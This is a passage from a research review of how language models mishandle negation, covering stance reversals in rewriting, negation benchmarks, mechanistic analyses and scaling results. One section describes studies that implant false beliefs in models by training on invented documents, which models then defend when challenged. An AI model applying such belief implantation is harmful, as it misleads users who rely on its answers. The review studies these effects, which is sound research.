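The researchers counted a claim's meaning as changed if any possible evidence would support one version but not the other. Under this rule, "approximately 20% better" differs from "20% better", because a result of 20.5% might support only the first. They counted "arguably outperforms" as the same as "consistently outperforms", though other readers might reasonably disagree, since "consistently" refers to how often the method wins.

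Two researchers judged 109 of the claims, and they agreed on 78.9% of these. Researchers often report agreement as kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

About 83% of the judgements on these claims were "unchanged". Two people who each gave that answer at random 83% of the time would agree on 0.83² + 0.17², or about 72%, of claims. The observed agreement was 78.9%, so kappa is (0.789 − 0.718) / (1 − 0.718), or 0.25, which is low. Kappa can be low when one answer is this common, even if people agree most of the time. AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, gives 0.71 for the same judgements.

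The disagreement came only partly from the statistics. One researcher found a change of meaning in 4.7% of judgements and another in 32.7%. The researchers did not all judge the same claims, but a gap that wide suggests that some were much stricter than others. A published rate of changed meaning can therefore depend heavily on who checked.

Very few of these changes are likely to be reversals. The rule tests whether two claims are equivalent, so adding "roughly" fails it just as dropping "not" does. None of Wu and colleagues' published examples of rewording turns a claim into its opposite. People should also find it easier to agree on reversals, as Bowman and colleagues' caption labellers did with contradictions.

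Wu and colleagues gave 11 open models original claims and more cautiously worded versions, each with a table or figure that either supported or refuted the claim. The cautious wording made all 11 models more likely to accept claims that the evidence refuted, by between 2.4 and 9.0 percentage points. A vaguer claim is harder to refute, so some of this increase may be justified. Overall accuracy changed little, because the models were usually too confident in their answers for such a small shift to change them.

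### Counting reversed stances directly

In *Stance Drift*, Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) counted reversals separately from other changes of stance. They had a model write an argument of up to 100 words for one of five positions (agree strongly, agree, neutral, disagree or disagree strongly) on a debate topic such as "We should increase fuel tax". The same model, without access to the earlier instruction, then read the argument and judged which of the five positions it took. They repeated this 100 times for each position on each of 112 topics.

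| Model | Reversed | Neutralised | Softened | Strengthened | Neutral given a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 18.0% | 0.0% | 8.7% | 15.8% | 13.7% |
| Gemma 3n | 17.8% | 8.2% | 4.1% | 16.5% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 10.3% | 1.2% | 8.5% | 17.4% | 11.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 9.7% | 0.9% | 2.2% | 24.6% | 5.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.8% | 0.5% | 5.7% | 12.2% | 6.5% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 6.9% | 1.5% | 1.4% | 19.1% | 3.0% |
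| Qwen3 | 5.2% | 0.1% | 6.5% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 32.8% | 5.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.5% | 0.1% | 2.4% | 24.4% | 4.0% |

These percentages are averages over all five starting positions, including neutral, which has no opposite. Among the four positions that could be reversed, the rates are a quarter higher, about 2.3% for GPT-5.4 and 22.5% for GPT-3.5-turbo.

For most of the models, the most common change was to strengthen a moderate position. Neutralising was rare, which seems at odds with the neutral essays in the money experiment. This may be because the models in this test were explicitly told which side to take, while many people who asked for an essay on money may not have chosen a side.

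Some of the changes happened when the model read the argument, not when it wrote it. To separate the two, nine people read 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments about the statement "The use of AI should be abandoned". When the instruction was to disagree, the model judged the arguments to be strongly opposed to the statement, but the human readers did not. When the instruction was to agree, most of the readers judged that all 20 arguments disagreed, so GPT-5.4 had written the opposite of what it was asked.

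This was a single topic, on which GPT-5.4 reversed positions far more often than it did on average. Liu and colleagues noticed that reversals often occurred in topics with words such as "ban", and in arguments with several negations. Someone who supports a ban opposes the thing being banned, so a model can easily confuse the two positions. Liu and colleagues also suggest that models may mistake a cautious argument in favour for an argument against when it makes concessions to the other side.

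Liu and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to compare its argument with the assigned position and revise it if necessary, then to do the same as an impartial reviewer. With these checks, the share of "agree" positions that ended up reversed rose from 7.6% to 25.2%. It fell to 1.0% when they also increased the amount of reasoning the model did before answering.

All these tests started from a position on a scale rather than a finished text, so the rates do not show how often a model reverses the stance of an essay it edits. A model editing an essay can see the writer's arguments, which should make the intended stance clearer. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* shows that reversals can still happen in editing, but how often is unknown.

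## Tests of whether models understand negation

Measuring how often a model reverses statements is slow, because someone has to compare every output with its source. Researchers have more often tested negation by itself, giving a model short texts with and without a "not" and checking whether its answers change as they should. These tests take little effort and usually have clear right answers, but it is less clear whether a model that fails them will also reverse statements when it summarises, translates or edits.

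### How a negation test works

Most tests start from a minimal pair. *What BERT is not* (2019), an early set of tests for language models, includes the pair "A robin is a …" and "A robin is not a …", with "bird" and "tree" as possible endings. "Bird" makes the first sentence true and the second false. *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (Rezaei and Blanco, 2025) reports that BERT, an early Google model, often gave the same ending to both sentences in such a pair. For example, its completions stated that a beagle is a type of dog and also that it is not.

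The tester then decides how the right answer should change. For a yes-or-no question, adding "not" usually turns a yes into a no. In NLI, the change depends on the pair. If the caption describes two dogs running through a field, negating "Animals are outdoors" turns an entailment into a contradiction. But "The dogs are chasing a stick" and "The dogs are not chasing a stick" should both be labelled neutral. A good test includes such cases, because otherwise a model could pass by changing its answer whenever it saw a negation cue.

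A test that pairs each question with its negation can be scored by single answers or by complete pairs, where both answers must be right. If the two questions in every pair have opposite answers, a model that ignores "not" answers both the same way, so it gets 50% of single answers right but no complete pairs. A model that gets a fraction p of single answers right gets between 2p − 1 and p of the pairs right, so 80% accuracy on single answers could mean anywhere from 60% to 80% of pairs. The pair score is better evidence that a model responds to the negation itself.

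### When "not" gave away the answer

In early NLI datasets, a negation could reveal the label. Crowd workers had to write a sentence that contradicted a given one, and negating something was a quick way to do it. For a photo of a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote, "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks."

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, measured how well such habits predict the correct label. They trained a simple word-counting classifier on only the second sentence of each pair. It chose the right label for 67% of the pairs in SNLI, the dataset that Bowman and colleagues built from photo captions, where always choosing the most common label would have scored 34%. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied texts, the classifier scored 54%, compared with 35% for the most common label.

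To find the words responsible, they compared how often a word and a label occurred together with how often they would have done so by chance:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

"Nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" were strongly associated with contradiction. But none of the five words most indicative of contradiction appeared in more than 7.6% of MultiNLI's contradictions, so negation was only one clue among many. Vague words such as "animal" were associated with entailment, and long sentences with neutral pairs.

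Gururangan and colleagues retested three leading NLI systems on SNLI. The best scored 93% on the pairs that a word-counting classifier had got right, but 73% on the others. A system that has learned to associate "not" with contradiction is also poor at detecting reversals. It would tend to miss a translation that drops a negation cue, because the output has no "not" in it, and to raise false alarms about negated sentences that are faithful to their source.

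Deleting the easy pairs does not solve the problem. Gururangan and colleagues pointed out that removing every contradiction containing "no" leaves the word mostly in neutral and entailed pairs, where it becomes a new clue. Changing who writes the pairs can help. In *IndoNLI* (2021), an Indonesian dataset, the three words most typical of contradictions were all negations when lay writers wrote the pairs, but only one of the top three was a negation when experts wrote them.

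### Datasets that made negation matter

Later datasets made the answer depend on what the negation meant. Another 2020 study led by Hossain found that the popular NLI datasets contained few negations and that deleting them often left the label unchanged. According to Rezaei and Blanco, the researchers then took 500 pairs from each of three datasets (SNLI, MultiNLI and the older RTE) and negated the main verb in the first text, the second or both. People labelled the resulting 4,500 pairs by hand. Because the labels came after the negations, a "not" no longer signalled that someone had set out to write a contradiction.

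Some test sets use negated main verbs. *Not another Negation Benchmark* (2022) covers negation that applies to only part of a clause, as in "not many" and "not one". "Not many people came" implies that a few did, while "Not one person came" means that nobody did, so detecting "not" isn't enough to tell them apart.

CondaQA (2022) tests whether a model can draw conclusions from a passage that contains negation. It has 14,182 question-answer pairs about Wikipedia passages, with more than 200 different negation cues, including "a lack of", "instead of" and "refuse". Crowd workers edited each passage in three ways. In an invented example, the question is "Could a school party travelling by bus use this bridge?"

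| Version | Passage | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The bridge is closed to lorries but not to buses. | Yes |
| Paraphrase | The bridge is closed to lorries, but buses may cross it. | Yes |
| Scope changed | The bridge is closed to buses but not to lorries. | No |
| Negation removed | The bridge is closed to lorries and buses. | No |

CondaQA's main score is group consistency, the share of questions that a model answers correctly for every version of the passage. UnifiedQA-v2, a question-answering model with 3 billion parameters, answered 73.3% of questions correctly when each version was scored separately, but only 42.2% correctly for all four versions. It answered 72.8% correctly for both the original and the paraphrase, but only 55.7% for both the original and the version with a changed scope. These results are from 2022 and are weak evidence about current models, but the gap shows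 how a single accuracy figure can overstate a model's ability.

*This is not a dataset* (2023), by García-Ferrero and colleagues, tests whether models can judge about 400,000 sentences true or false. According to Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, models in 2023 relied on superficial cues, and further training on the sentences reduced this reliance but did not eliminate it.

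### Negation, contradiction and paraphrase

Thunder-NUBench, by So and colleagues, requires a model to pick the exact negation of a sentence from four options. Each of the 1,261 test questions has the same kinds of option. For the invented sentence "The clinic that opened in May treats children", they might be:

| Option | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Standard negation (correct) | The clinic that opened in May does not treat children. |
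| Local negation | The clinic that did not open in May treats children. |
| Contradiction | The clinic that opened in May treats only adults. |
| Paraphrase | Children can get treatment at the clinic that opened in May. |

The standard negation reverses the truth of the whole sentence. For a sentence with two parts, this follows the rules of logic:

- not (P and Q) = (not P) or (not Q)
- not (if P, then Q) = P and (not Q)

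So and colleagues tested models from several families, including Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, and analysed the errors of Llama 3.1 8B in detail. Without worked examples, it got 46% to 54% of questions wrong, depending on the instructions and how it had to answer. Random guessing would get 75% wrong. After training on 3,772 sentences paired with their negations, it got 21% to 36% wrong.

Most of these errors do not show that the model confused a statement with its opposite. Between 71% and 74% of the wrong choices before training were local negations, and the model was most likely to choose one when the sentence had two main clauses. For example, the local negation of "He submitted the report and attended the meeting" is "He submitted the report and did not attend the meeting", which contradicts the original but is not its exact negation. A model that chose it would have failed the question despite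 correctly picking a sentence that conflicts with the original.

Choosing the paraphrase is the error most like missing a reversal, because the model has treated two sentences with the same meaning as opposites. Before training, paraphrases made up 2% to 14% of Llama's wrong choices. That is about 1% to 7% of all questions, far below the overall error rate of about half.

### Finding the cue and its scope

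Yanaka and Yamamoto tested separately whether models could name the negation cue in a sentence and whether they could identify its scope. They used 1,078 sentences from online reviews, each with the cue "not", "no" or "n't", and two open models, GPT-J-6B from 2021 and the more recent Qwen3-4B. In the scope tasks, the cue was already marked and the model had to answer in one of four formats. The prompt contained ten worked examples but no instruction, so the model also had to infer the task from these.

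| Task | GPT-J-6B | Qwen3-4B | Simple baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the cue | 62.0% | 64.3% | 64.7% |
| Copy out the scope | 56.9% | 76.0% | 55.7% |
| Put brackets around the scope | 22.6% | 69.8% | 55.7% |
| Give the last word of the scope | 24.5% | 32.6% | 56.9% |
| Label each token 0 or 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 55.7% |

Qwen3-4B clearly beat the baseline in only two of the five tasks. However, it could copy out the right words but failed to label the same words with ones, so its trouble there was with the format, not the negation. Its 64% score for naming the cue is also unlikely to reflect a failure to recognise "not", since the answer is always one of three short forms. The model may have misunderstood the task shown in the examples.

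Yanaka and Yamamoto also summarised the effect of the ten examples as a list of numbers, called a function vector, and added it to a model's internal activity while it handled a new sentence without examples. They used only sentences that the model had handled correctly with the examples. The best results with this kind of method were about 90% correct for GPT-J-6B and 80% for Qwen3-4B on naming the cue, but between 0% and 50% on scope. This suggests that the models represent scope less clearly than cues, although the longer answers in the scope tasks may also have been harder to produce this way.

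### "Incorrect" and "not correct"

In July 2026 Hasan and colleagues published a test of reasoning with words such as "probably", "might" and "must". It has 14,320 short English questions, such as whether it is probable that Savir will be at a party if he must be there. The researchers asked each question in affirmative and negated forms and switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could.

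Hasan and colleagues tested 29 models and found that accuracy across all of them was 52.3% when the negation was a prefix, as in "Is it incorrect that …?", and 33.6% when it was a separate word, as in "Is it not correct that …?" The statement being judged and the answer they counted as right were the same in both cases. The models came from the Gemma 3, Gemma 4, Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3 families, along with Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini, two gpt-oss models, two Aya Expanse models, Granite 3.2 and Mistral 7B.

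| Model | Accuracy, prefix | Accuracy, "not" | "Yes" answers, prefix | "Yes" answers, "not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 77.6% | 13.7% | 9.9% | 75.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 17.5% | 23.5% | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.1% | 20.8% | 10.0% | 66.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 63.2% | 29.8% | 23.8% | 58.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.7% | 59.1% | 31.1% | 17.1% |

Sonnet's accuracy of 17.5% on yes-or-no questions is much worse than guessing, so it was consistently giving the answer that the test counted as wrong. The likely reason is that "Is it not correct that Savir will probably come?" can be a request for confirmation, like "Isn't it correct …?", in which case "yes" means that he probably will come. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity. If every "not" question had this meaning, the right answers would all switch, and Sonnet would score about 82%, Opus 79% and Gemma 86%, all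 at least as high as with the prefix. Most of the gap for these models probably comes from how they interpreted the question, not from an inability to understand "not".

Many models in the test also favoured one answer whatever the question. Qwen3 0.6B scored 54.8% overall by nearly always answering "yes". Hasan and colleagues therefore also scored each model by the lower of its accuracies on questions whose answer was "yes" and questions whose answer was "no". Only 9 of the 29 models scored above 50% on this measure. Leaving out the negated questions raised the number only to 10, so negation was not the main reason models favoured one answer.

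### "Should" and "should not"

In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) had models read about a moral dilemma and agree or disagree with a proposal about what someone should do. Hasan and colleagues cite this audit, in which small open models reportedly endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time after a simple negation and 100% after a more complex one. The models themselves were not prohibited from doing anything, although the audit's earlier title, *When Prohibitions Become Permissions*, makes it sound like a test of whether models obey negative instructions.

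There were 14 dilemmas, two from each of seven fields such as medicine and finance. In one, a repairman who cannot afford surgery for his daughter could easily rob a store. Each of 16 models answered 30 times for each of four wordings. The models were:

- small open models: Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 3 4B, Granite 3.3 2B and Phi-4-mini;
- US commercial models: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, xAI's Grok 4.1 with and without reasoning, and three OpenAI models (GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2);
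- Chinese models: DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.6, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-8B.

Elkins and Chun counted both agreement with "He should rob the store" and disagreement with "He should not rob the store" as endorsing the robbery. The table gives the share of answers counted as endorsements across all the dilemmas.

| Wording | Small open | US commercial | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| He should rob the store | 24% | 25% | 37% |
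| He should not rob the store | 77% | 34% | 21% |
| He should save his daughter even if it means he must rob the store | 31% | 32% | 39% |
| He should not save his daughter if it means he must rob the store | 100% | 57% | 44% |

The small models disagreed with the "should not" proposals 77% of the time, which does not mean that they recommended robbery. They agreed with the "should not" proposals 23% of the time and with the "should" proposals 24% of the time, so adding "not" made almost no difference to how often they agreed. A model that disagreed with everything would score 0% in the first row and 100% in the second without endorsing any action. The last row is even harder to interpret, because its wording changes more than the negation.

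Human coders confirmed that the count was too high. They read 198 of the answers, including the models' explanations, and judged that 39 of the 102 counted as endorsements were not endorsements. In 25 of those 39, the explanation opposed the action. Based on the coders' labels, weighted to represent all the models, support was 34% for the plain proposal, 26% for the simple negation and 42% for the complex one. The models' answers still shifted with the wording, but much less than in the headline figures.

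Every model's answers varied with the wording by more than chance would explain. Letting a model reason first seems to help, as Grok 4.1's largest gap between wordings was 47 percentage points without reasoning and 20 with it. Elkins and Chun hypothesise that the same weakness affects how models follow instructions, but they did not test this, so the audit is not evidence that an agent would read "do not delete anything" as permission to delete.

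### Do the tests predict reversals?

Most tests of negation require a model to work out what follows from a negated statement, but transforming a text often doesn't. To translate "The bridge is not open", a model has to notice the negation and put it in the right place in the new sentence. The source is in view throughout, so the model can often just carry the "not" across. Tests that ask for longer writing often provide no source to copy. Varshney, Raj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating and Addressing Hallucinations of LLMs in Tasks Involving Negation*, found considerable hallucination in three older open models, LLaMA-2-chat, Vicuna and Orca-2, but two of their four tasks, generating facts and completing false premises, gave the models no source text to copy.

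Results for four open models suggest that a model can preserve negation in translation and still handle negated questions poorly. In the translation study by Nguyen and colleagues, Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B each preserved the polarity of at least 93% of the sentences, even in the harder test. Yet Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* that the same four models kept their original answer in 47% to 71% of cases when a question was negated. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different material, but the gap is too wide for failure on negated questions to imply frequent reversals in translation.

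No published study appears to have measured both failures on negation tests and reversals in the same models. The closest is a 2021 study by Tang and colleagues, who counted negation errors in their own translation systems and examined the systems' internal representations. These representations separated negation words from other words very well, but the systems still mistranslated some negations. The study did not test inference, and its systems were older and more specialised than general language models.

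A direct study of whether models that fail negation tests also reverse negated statements would need a lot of text. Suppose a model translated 1,000 negated statements and reversed 1% of them, and separately answered a test question about each statement and got half of them wrong. If the two failures were unrelated, about five of the ten reversals would fall on statements whose test question the model had also failed. Seven or more would do so by chance about 17% of the time, so that result would be weak evidence that the failures were related. Nine or more would do so by chance only about 1% of the time. A study that reused the few hundred sentences of a typical translation test could easily find no reversals.

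Negation tests may predict reversals better when summarising, translating or editing a text requires inference. A model has to check a sweeping denial such as "No other significant symptoms" against the whole consultation before writing it. The editor that changed "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" had to keep track of which side of a comparison was negated. CondaQA's changes of scope and Thunder-NUBench's local negations are closer to these tasks than a question about robins is, but nobody has checked whether models that do badly on these tests also make more reversals.

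A model can also reverse a statement through inference, which a negation test would not reveal. When Rezaei and Blanco asked Llama 2 and GPT-4 to add or remove a negation in Wikipedia sentences and change nothing else, the models kept making other changes that preserved the original meaning. Rezaei and Blanco suspect that the models were avoiding statements that contradict known facts. If so, a model summarising a document that denies something widely believed might reverse the denial, even if it fully understood the negation.

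## The argument that larger models will not remove the failure

Developers have improved language models largely by scaling them, which means giving them more parameters, more training text and more computing power. If scaling also improves how models handle negation, reversals might disappear without anyone working on them directly. The argument that they will not has four steps:

1. Strong models still fail on negation.
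2. The cause lies in how models learn and compute negation, not in their size.
3. Failures on negation tests carry over to the texts that models summarise, translate and edit.
4. So scale alone will not remove reversals.

Evidence supports the first two steps, though less strongly than their wording suggests. The third step is the weakest, and without it the fourth has little to do with summaries or translations.

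### Models that repeat their answer

The main evidence for the first step is an October 2026 study by Yoon and colleagues, who compared answers to pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" They took the ordinary questions from six existing tests, two on facts, two on reasoning about invented people and places, and two on pictures. A program negated each question with "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". A model judge rejected 17% of the pairs, mostly because "never" seemed to add a reference to time, leaving 105,048 pairs.

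Yoon and colleagues took the questions a model had answered correctly, negated them, and counted how often the model gave the same answer, which was now wrong.

| Model | Ordinary questions answered correctly | Same answer repeated under negation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 32.6% | 60.9% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 41.9% | 52.6% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 44.8% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 47.2% | 47.1% |
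| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 39.3% | 71.1% |
| OLMo 3, 7 billion | 32.4% | 54.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3% | 52.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3% | 39.7% |

The figures are averages over all six tests, except for Llama and OLMo, whose figures cover only the four tests without pictures. The two commercial models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, gave the most correct answers, yet Luna repeated itself about as often as the 12-billion-parameter Gemma. Sonnet 5's repetition rate ranged from 26% on one picture test to 65% on one reasoning test.

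When the models changed their answer, 87% to 98% of the new answers were of the right kind, such as another city. The negation therefore affected the models, but often too weakly to change their first answer.

### An odd question

Hardly anyone asks "What is not the capital of Spain?" The question has thousands of right answers, and there is no obvious reason to want one. A person asked this might assume it was a mistake and reply "Madrid", and a model trained to be helpful might do the same. Yoon and colleagues told their model judge not to reject a question merely for being unusual in conversation, and not to treat having many right answers as a defect. People checked the wording of the questions and the scoring of the answers but did not answer the questions themselves, so there is no human error rate to compare with Sonnet 5's 40%.

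Some of the evidence counts against this objection. Users are unlikely to type "by no means" by accident, and a model that detected a possible slip could mention it. But the test cannot distinguish a model that misses the negation from one that detects it but treats it as a mistake. Hasan and colleagues had the same difficulty with "Is it not correct that …?", which several strong models seem to have treated as a request for agreement.

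Both studies show that strong models give literally wrong answers to certain negated questions, but neither shows that the models misread a plain statement such as "The patient does not smoke".

### Rules that fix the meaning of "not"

Strong models can do much better when the prompt makes clear what "not" means. Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026), in *Not What You Meant*, tested this with sets of logical rules in which "not p" means, roughly, that nothing establishes p. Under this kind of negation, the same rules can support different answers, depending on the convention in force. Suppose a hospital's rota has two rules:

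- Anna is on duty if Ben is not on duty.
- Ben is on duty if Anna is not on duty.

Two rotas are consistent with the rules, one with only Anna on duty and one with only Ben. Whether Anna is on duty then has four possible answers:

| Convention | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Credulous | Yes | She is on duty in at least one consistent rota. |
| Sceptical | No | She is not on duty in every consistent rota. |
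| Well-founded | Undefined | The rules establish neither answer. |
| Step-by-step proof | The search never ends | Settling Anna's case requires settling Ben's, which requires settling Anna's. |

Bao and colleagues generated 120 such puzzles, with longer chains of rules, and used logic software to find the right answer under each convention. They then asked models for the answer under a convention named in the prompt. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which is in the same family as Luna, got every question right. OpenAI's older o4-mini got 94.8% right. Nearly all its errors were under the well-founded convention, where it identified a loop as undefined but then treated the result as false.

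Three open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters scored 31% to 74%, depending on the model and the convention. One of them, DeepSeek-R1 32B, is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. It scored 31% to 72%, so reasoning first was not enough to prevent the failure.

Claude Sonnet 5 made no errors on chains of negated rules, but when questions it had answered correctly were negated, it gave the same answer to 40% of them. It can clearly reason with negation. The first step of the argument therefore holds only in a narrower form, which is that strong models fail on some kinds of negated question, particularly short, unusual ones whose ordinary version has a familiar answer.

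### Suppressing one answer and promoting another

The second step is about causes. Yoon and colleagues traced how negation travels through four open models, in most detail through the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Two kinds of component matter here. Attention heads bring information from earlier words to the point where the model is working, and neurons then transform that information. For "What is not the capital of Spain?", the process runs roughly like this:

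1. In early layers, the words that name the kind of answer ("the capital of") pick up the effect of "not".
2. In the middle layers, this information reaches the end of the prompt, where the model forms its answer. There it appears as a shift in much the same direction whatever the question.
3. Heads that would normally retrieve "Madrid" by attending to "Spain" now attend to it less.
4. Other heads strengthen the general category, so the answer will still be a city.
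5. Certain neurons promote a particular member of that category, such as "Paris".

When a question is negated, the model weakens the original answer and promotes a default one, rather than using its knowledge of the right answer to work out what to exclude. The default tends to be the same across a category, and the model usually gives it as the answer. If the default is "Paris" and the question is "What is not the capital of France?", the neurons promote the answer that the model should reject. In 42 of 44 combinations of model and test, models changed their answer less often when the default matched the original answer.

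A simple inequality describes the failure. Let g be the lead that the original answer has over its nearest rival in the ordinary question, and let s be the amount by which the negation reduces this lead. The model repeats its answer when

s < g

A confident answer has a large g, so the same push from "not" is less likely to overturn it. On average, the six open models repeated their answers more often when they were more confident, although the pattern differed between models. The push was also weaker in the failures. In one head of the Gemma model, attention to words such as "Spain" fell from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model changed its answer, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when it repeated the answer. Doubling the response of 256 neurons cut repetition in the failed cases from 100% to 58.6%.

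Scaling could therefore make the failure worse. A larger model encodes more facts and assigns them higher confidence, which increases g, so its performance on negated questions improves only if s grows faster. In the Gemma family, s seems to have grown faster, since the share of repeated answers fell from 61% to 37% as the models grew.

It is less certain how well this account applies to other models. When Yoon and colleagues removed the shift in step 2, Gemma 3 12B returned to its original answer in 42% of cases, compared with 5% without the change. In Qwen3.5 9B, the same change raised the share only from 1% to 12%.

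### Fixing the weakness without a larger model

Yoon and colleagues then trained Gemma 3 12B to respond more strongly to negation. A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, before it converts the scores into probabilities. The training target exaggerates the change that negation already makes:

target = ordinary + β × (negated − ordinary)

"Ordinary" and "negated" stand for the logits on the two versions of the question, and β is at least 1. Suppose "Madrid" leads "Paris" by 4 points on the ordinary question and by 1 on the negated one. The negation has moved the gap by 3 points, which is not enough to put "Paris" ahead. With β = 2, the gap becomes 4 − 2 × 3 = −2, so "Paris" leads by 2. The method uses the smallest β that makes the rival answer lead by a set fraction of the original lead, so confident answers get a larger correction.

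| Gemma 3 12B | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answer changed, same test as in training | 58.1% | 96.6% |
| Answer changed, five other tests | 46.9% | 85.0% |
| Average on four tests of general ability | 78.0% | 77.7% |

More conventional training on suitable alternatives changed answers about as often, but the model gave the same few substitutes almost every time.

This strongly supports the second step, because most of the model's failures went away while its size stayed the same. It also makes the argument less worrying, because it suggests developers could fix the weakness with few resources if they chose to. But the training used the same odd kind of question as the test, and the tests did not include summaries or translations.

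### Shortcuts in the later layers

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, used more natural prompts and found a different cause of failure. They wrote 648 pairs of unfinished sentences, such as "An animal that can fly is a …" and "An animal that cannot fly is a …", and checked whether a model preferred the right ending to the wrong one. Guessing would score 50%.

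| Model | Ordinary sentences | Negated sentences | Negated, late attention switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 64.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 66.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 96.3% | 45.2% | 65.9% |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 68.7% |

Adding the negation shifted the models' preference towards the right ending in 95% to 98% of pairs, though often too little to change the choice. Zhou and colleagues attribute the errors to attention in the later layers, which favours words that often occur together, such as "fly" and "bird". When they stopped the later attention heads from bringing in information from the rest of the sentence, accuracy on negated sentences rose by between 8 and 21 percentage points. These gains are somewhat overstated, because they reported the best result over all possible starting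 layers, chosen on the same sentences. Even then, the models got a third of the negated sentences wrong.

The two studies also differ on how models succeed. Zhou and colleagues found that the middle layers mostly build a representation of the negated idea, so that "not gas" becomes something like "solid". A model judge found words related to the negated idea among those the middle layers promoted most in over 80% of examples, but found words related to the original idea among those they suppressed most in only a little over 30%. Yoon and colleagues found that models suppressed the original answer and promoted a fixed favourite. The difference may come from the questions, since "not a gas" suggests solids and liquids while "not the capital of Spain" suggests no particular answer.

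The results differ again for GPT-2 Small, a much smaller model from 2019. In *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) located most of its sensitivity to negation in a few attention heads in layers 4 to 6. Disabling those heads weakened this sensitivity on the researchers' own sentences but slightly improved it on an outside set. How models process negation may well vary by model and task, so the second step of the argument cannot rely on a single mechanism.

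### What training teaches

Zhou and colleagues also tracked OLMo 2 through its training. Its accuracy on negated sentences dropped sharply early on, then rose and levelled off. They conclude that the shortcut forms while the model learns to predict ordinary text, where "fly" and "bird" often appear together.

Training can also teach a model something that its training documents deny. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 40,000 invented documents that supported a false claim, such as that people usually bake cakes at 450 °F. The model then used the claim in related tasks, such as writing software for an oven, and defended it when challenged. Even when the documents were labelled as false, training made the model more likely to accept the claims, except for egregious ones that contradict basic knowledge.

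*Negation Neglect* (2026) reports that models trained on documents that mark a claim as false learn to treat the claim as true, unless the denial is part of the claim. In an invented example, "The following is false: the bridge opened in 1950" would teach a model that the bridge opened in 1950, while "The bridge did not open in 1950" would not. A plausible reason is that training rewards a model for predicting each word in turn. The first version contains the false sentence, so the model learns to predict it, whereas the second does not contain it.

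These findings concern what a model remembers from its training, not how it reads a document a user gives it. They matter for reversals only indirectly, when a source denies something the model has learned to accept. Slocum and colleagues also tested mainly one size of model, so their results do not show whether the effect weakens with scale.

### Inverse scaling in 2022 and 2023

The idea that size might not help with negation became well known through the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the 99 entries and the 11 winners. One winner was NeQA, a set of 300 multiple-choice questions that a program had negated by adding "not" after "is". People agreed with the intended answers 98% of the time. Small models guessed at random. In many model families, the larger models scored below chance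 because they chose the correct answer to the original question despite the "not".

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested Google's PaLM, whose largest version was trained with about five times as much computing power as any model in the contest. Performance on six of the eleven tasks fell with size and then rose again. On the negation task, even the best PaLM model stayed close to chance, but when the prompt included one worked example with its reasoning written out, larger models did better than smaller ones.

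Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Positive Scaling*, explained the U shape by splitting the task into two skills. One is answering the ordinary question, which improved steadily with size. The other is telling the negated question from the ordinary one, which stayed poor up to a certain size and then improved quickly. If a is a model's accuracy on ordinary two-choice questions, u is the share of negations it takes into account, and the two are independent, then

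accuracy on negated questions = u × a + (1 − u) × (1 − a)

| Invented model | a | u | Accuracy on negated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Medium | 80% | 10% | 26% |
| Large | 95% | 90% | 86% |

The medium model does worst because it can answer the underlying question but overlooks the negation. Better prompts and better training moved the point at which performance starts to improve with size to smaller models. When Zhang and colleagues asked the questions without worked examples, larger models did worse in three of the four families they tested. When the prompt included worked examples with reasoning, larger models did better in all four. OpenAI's GPT-3 models got worse with size, but the versions with further training in following instructions got worse and then better.

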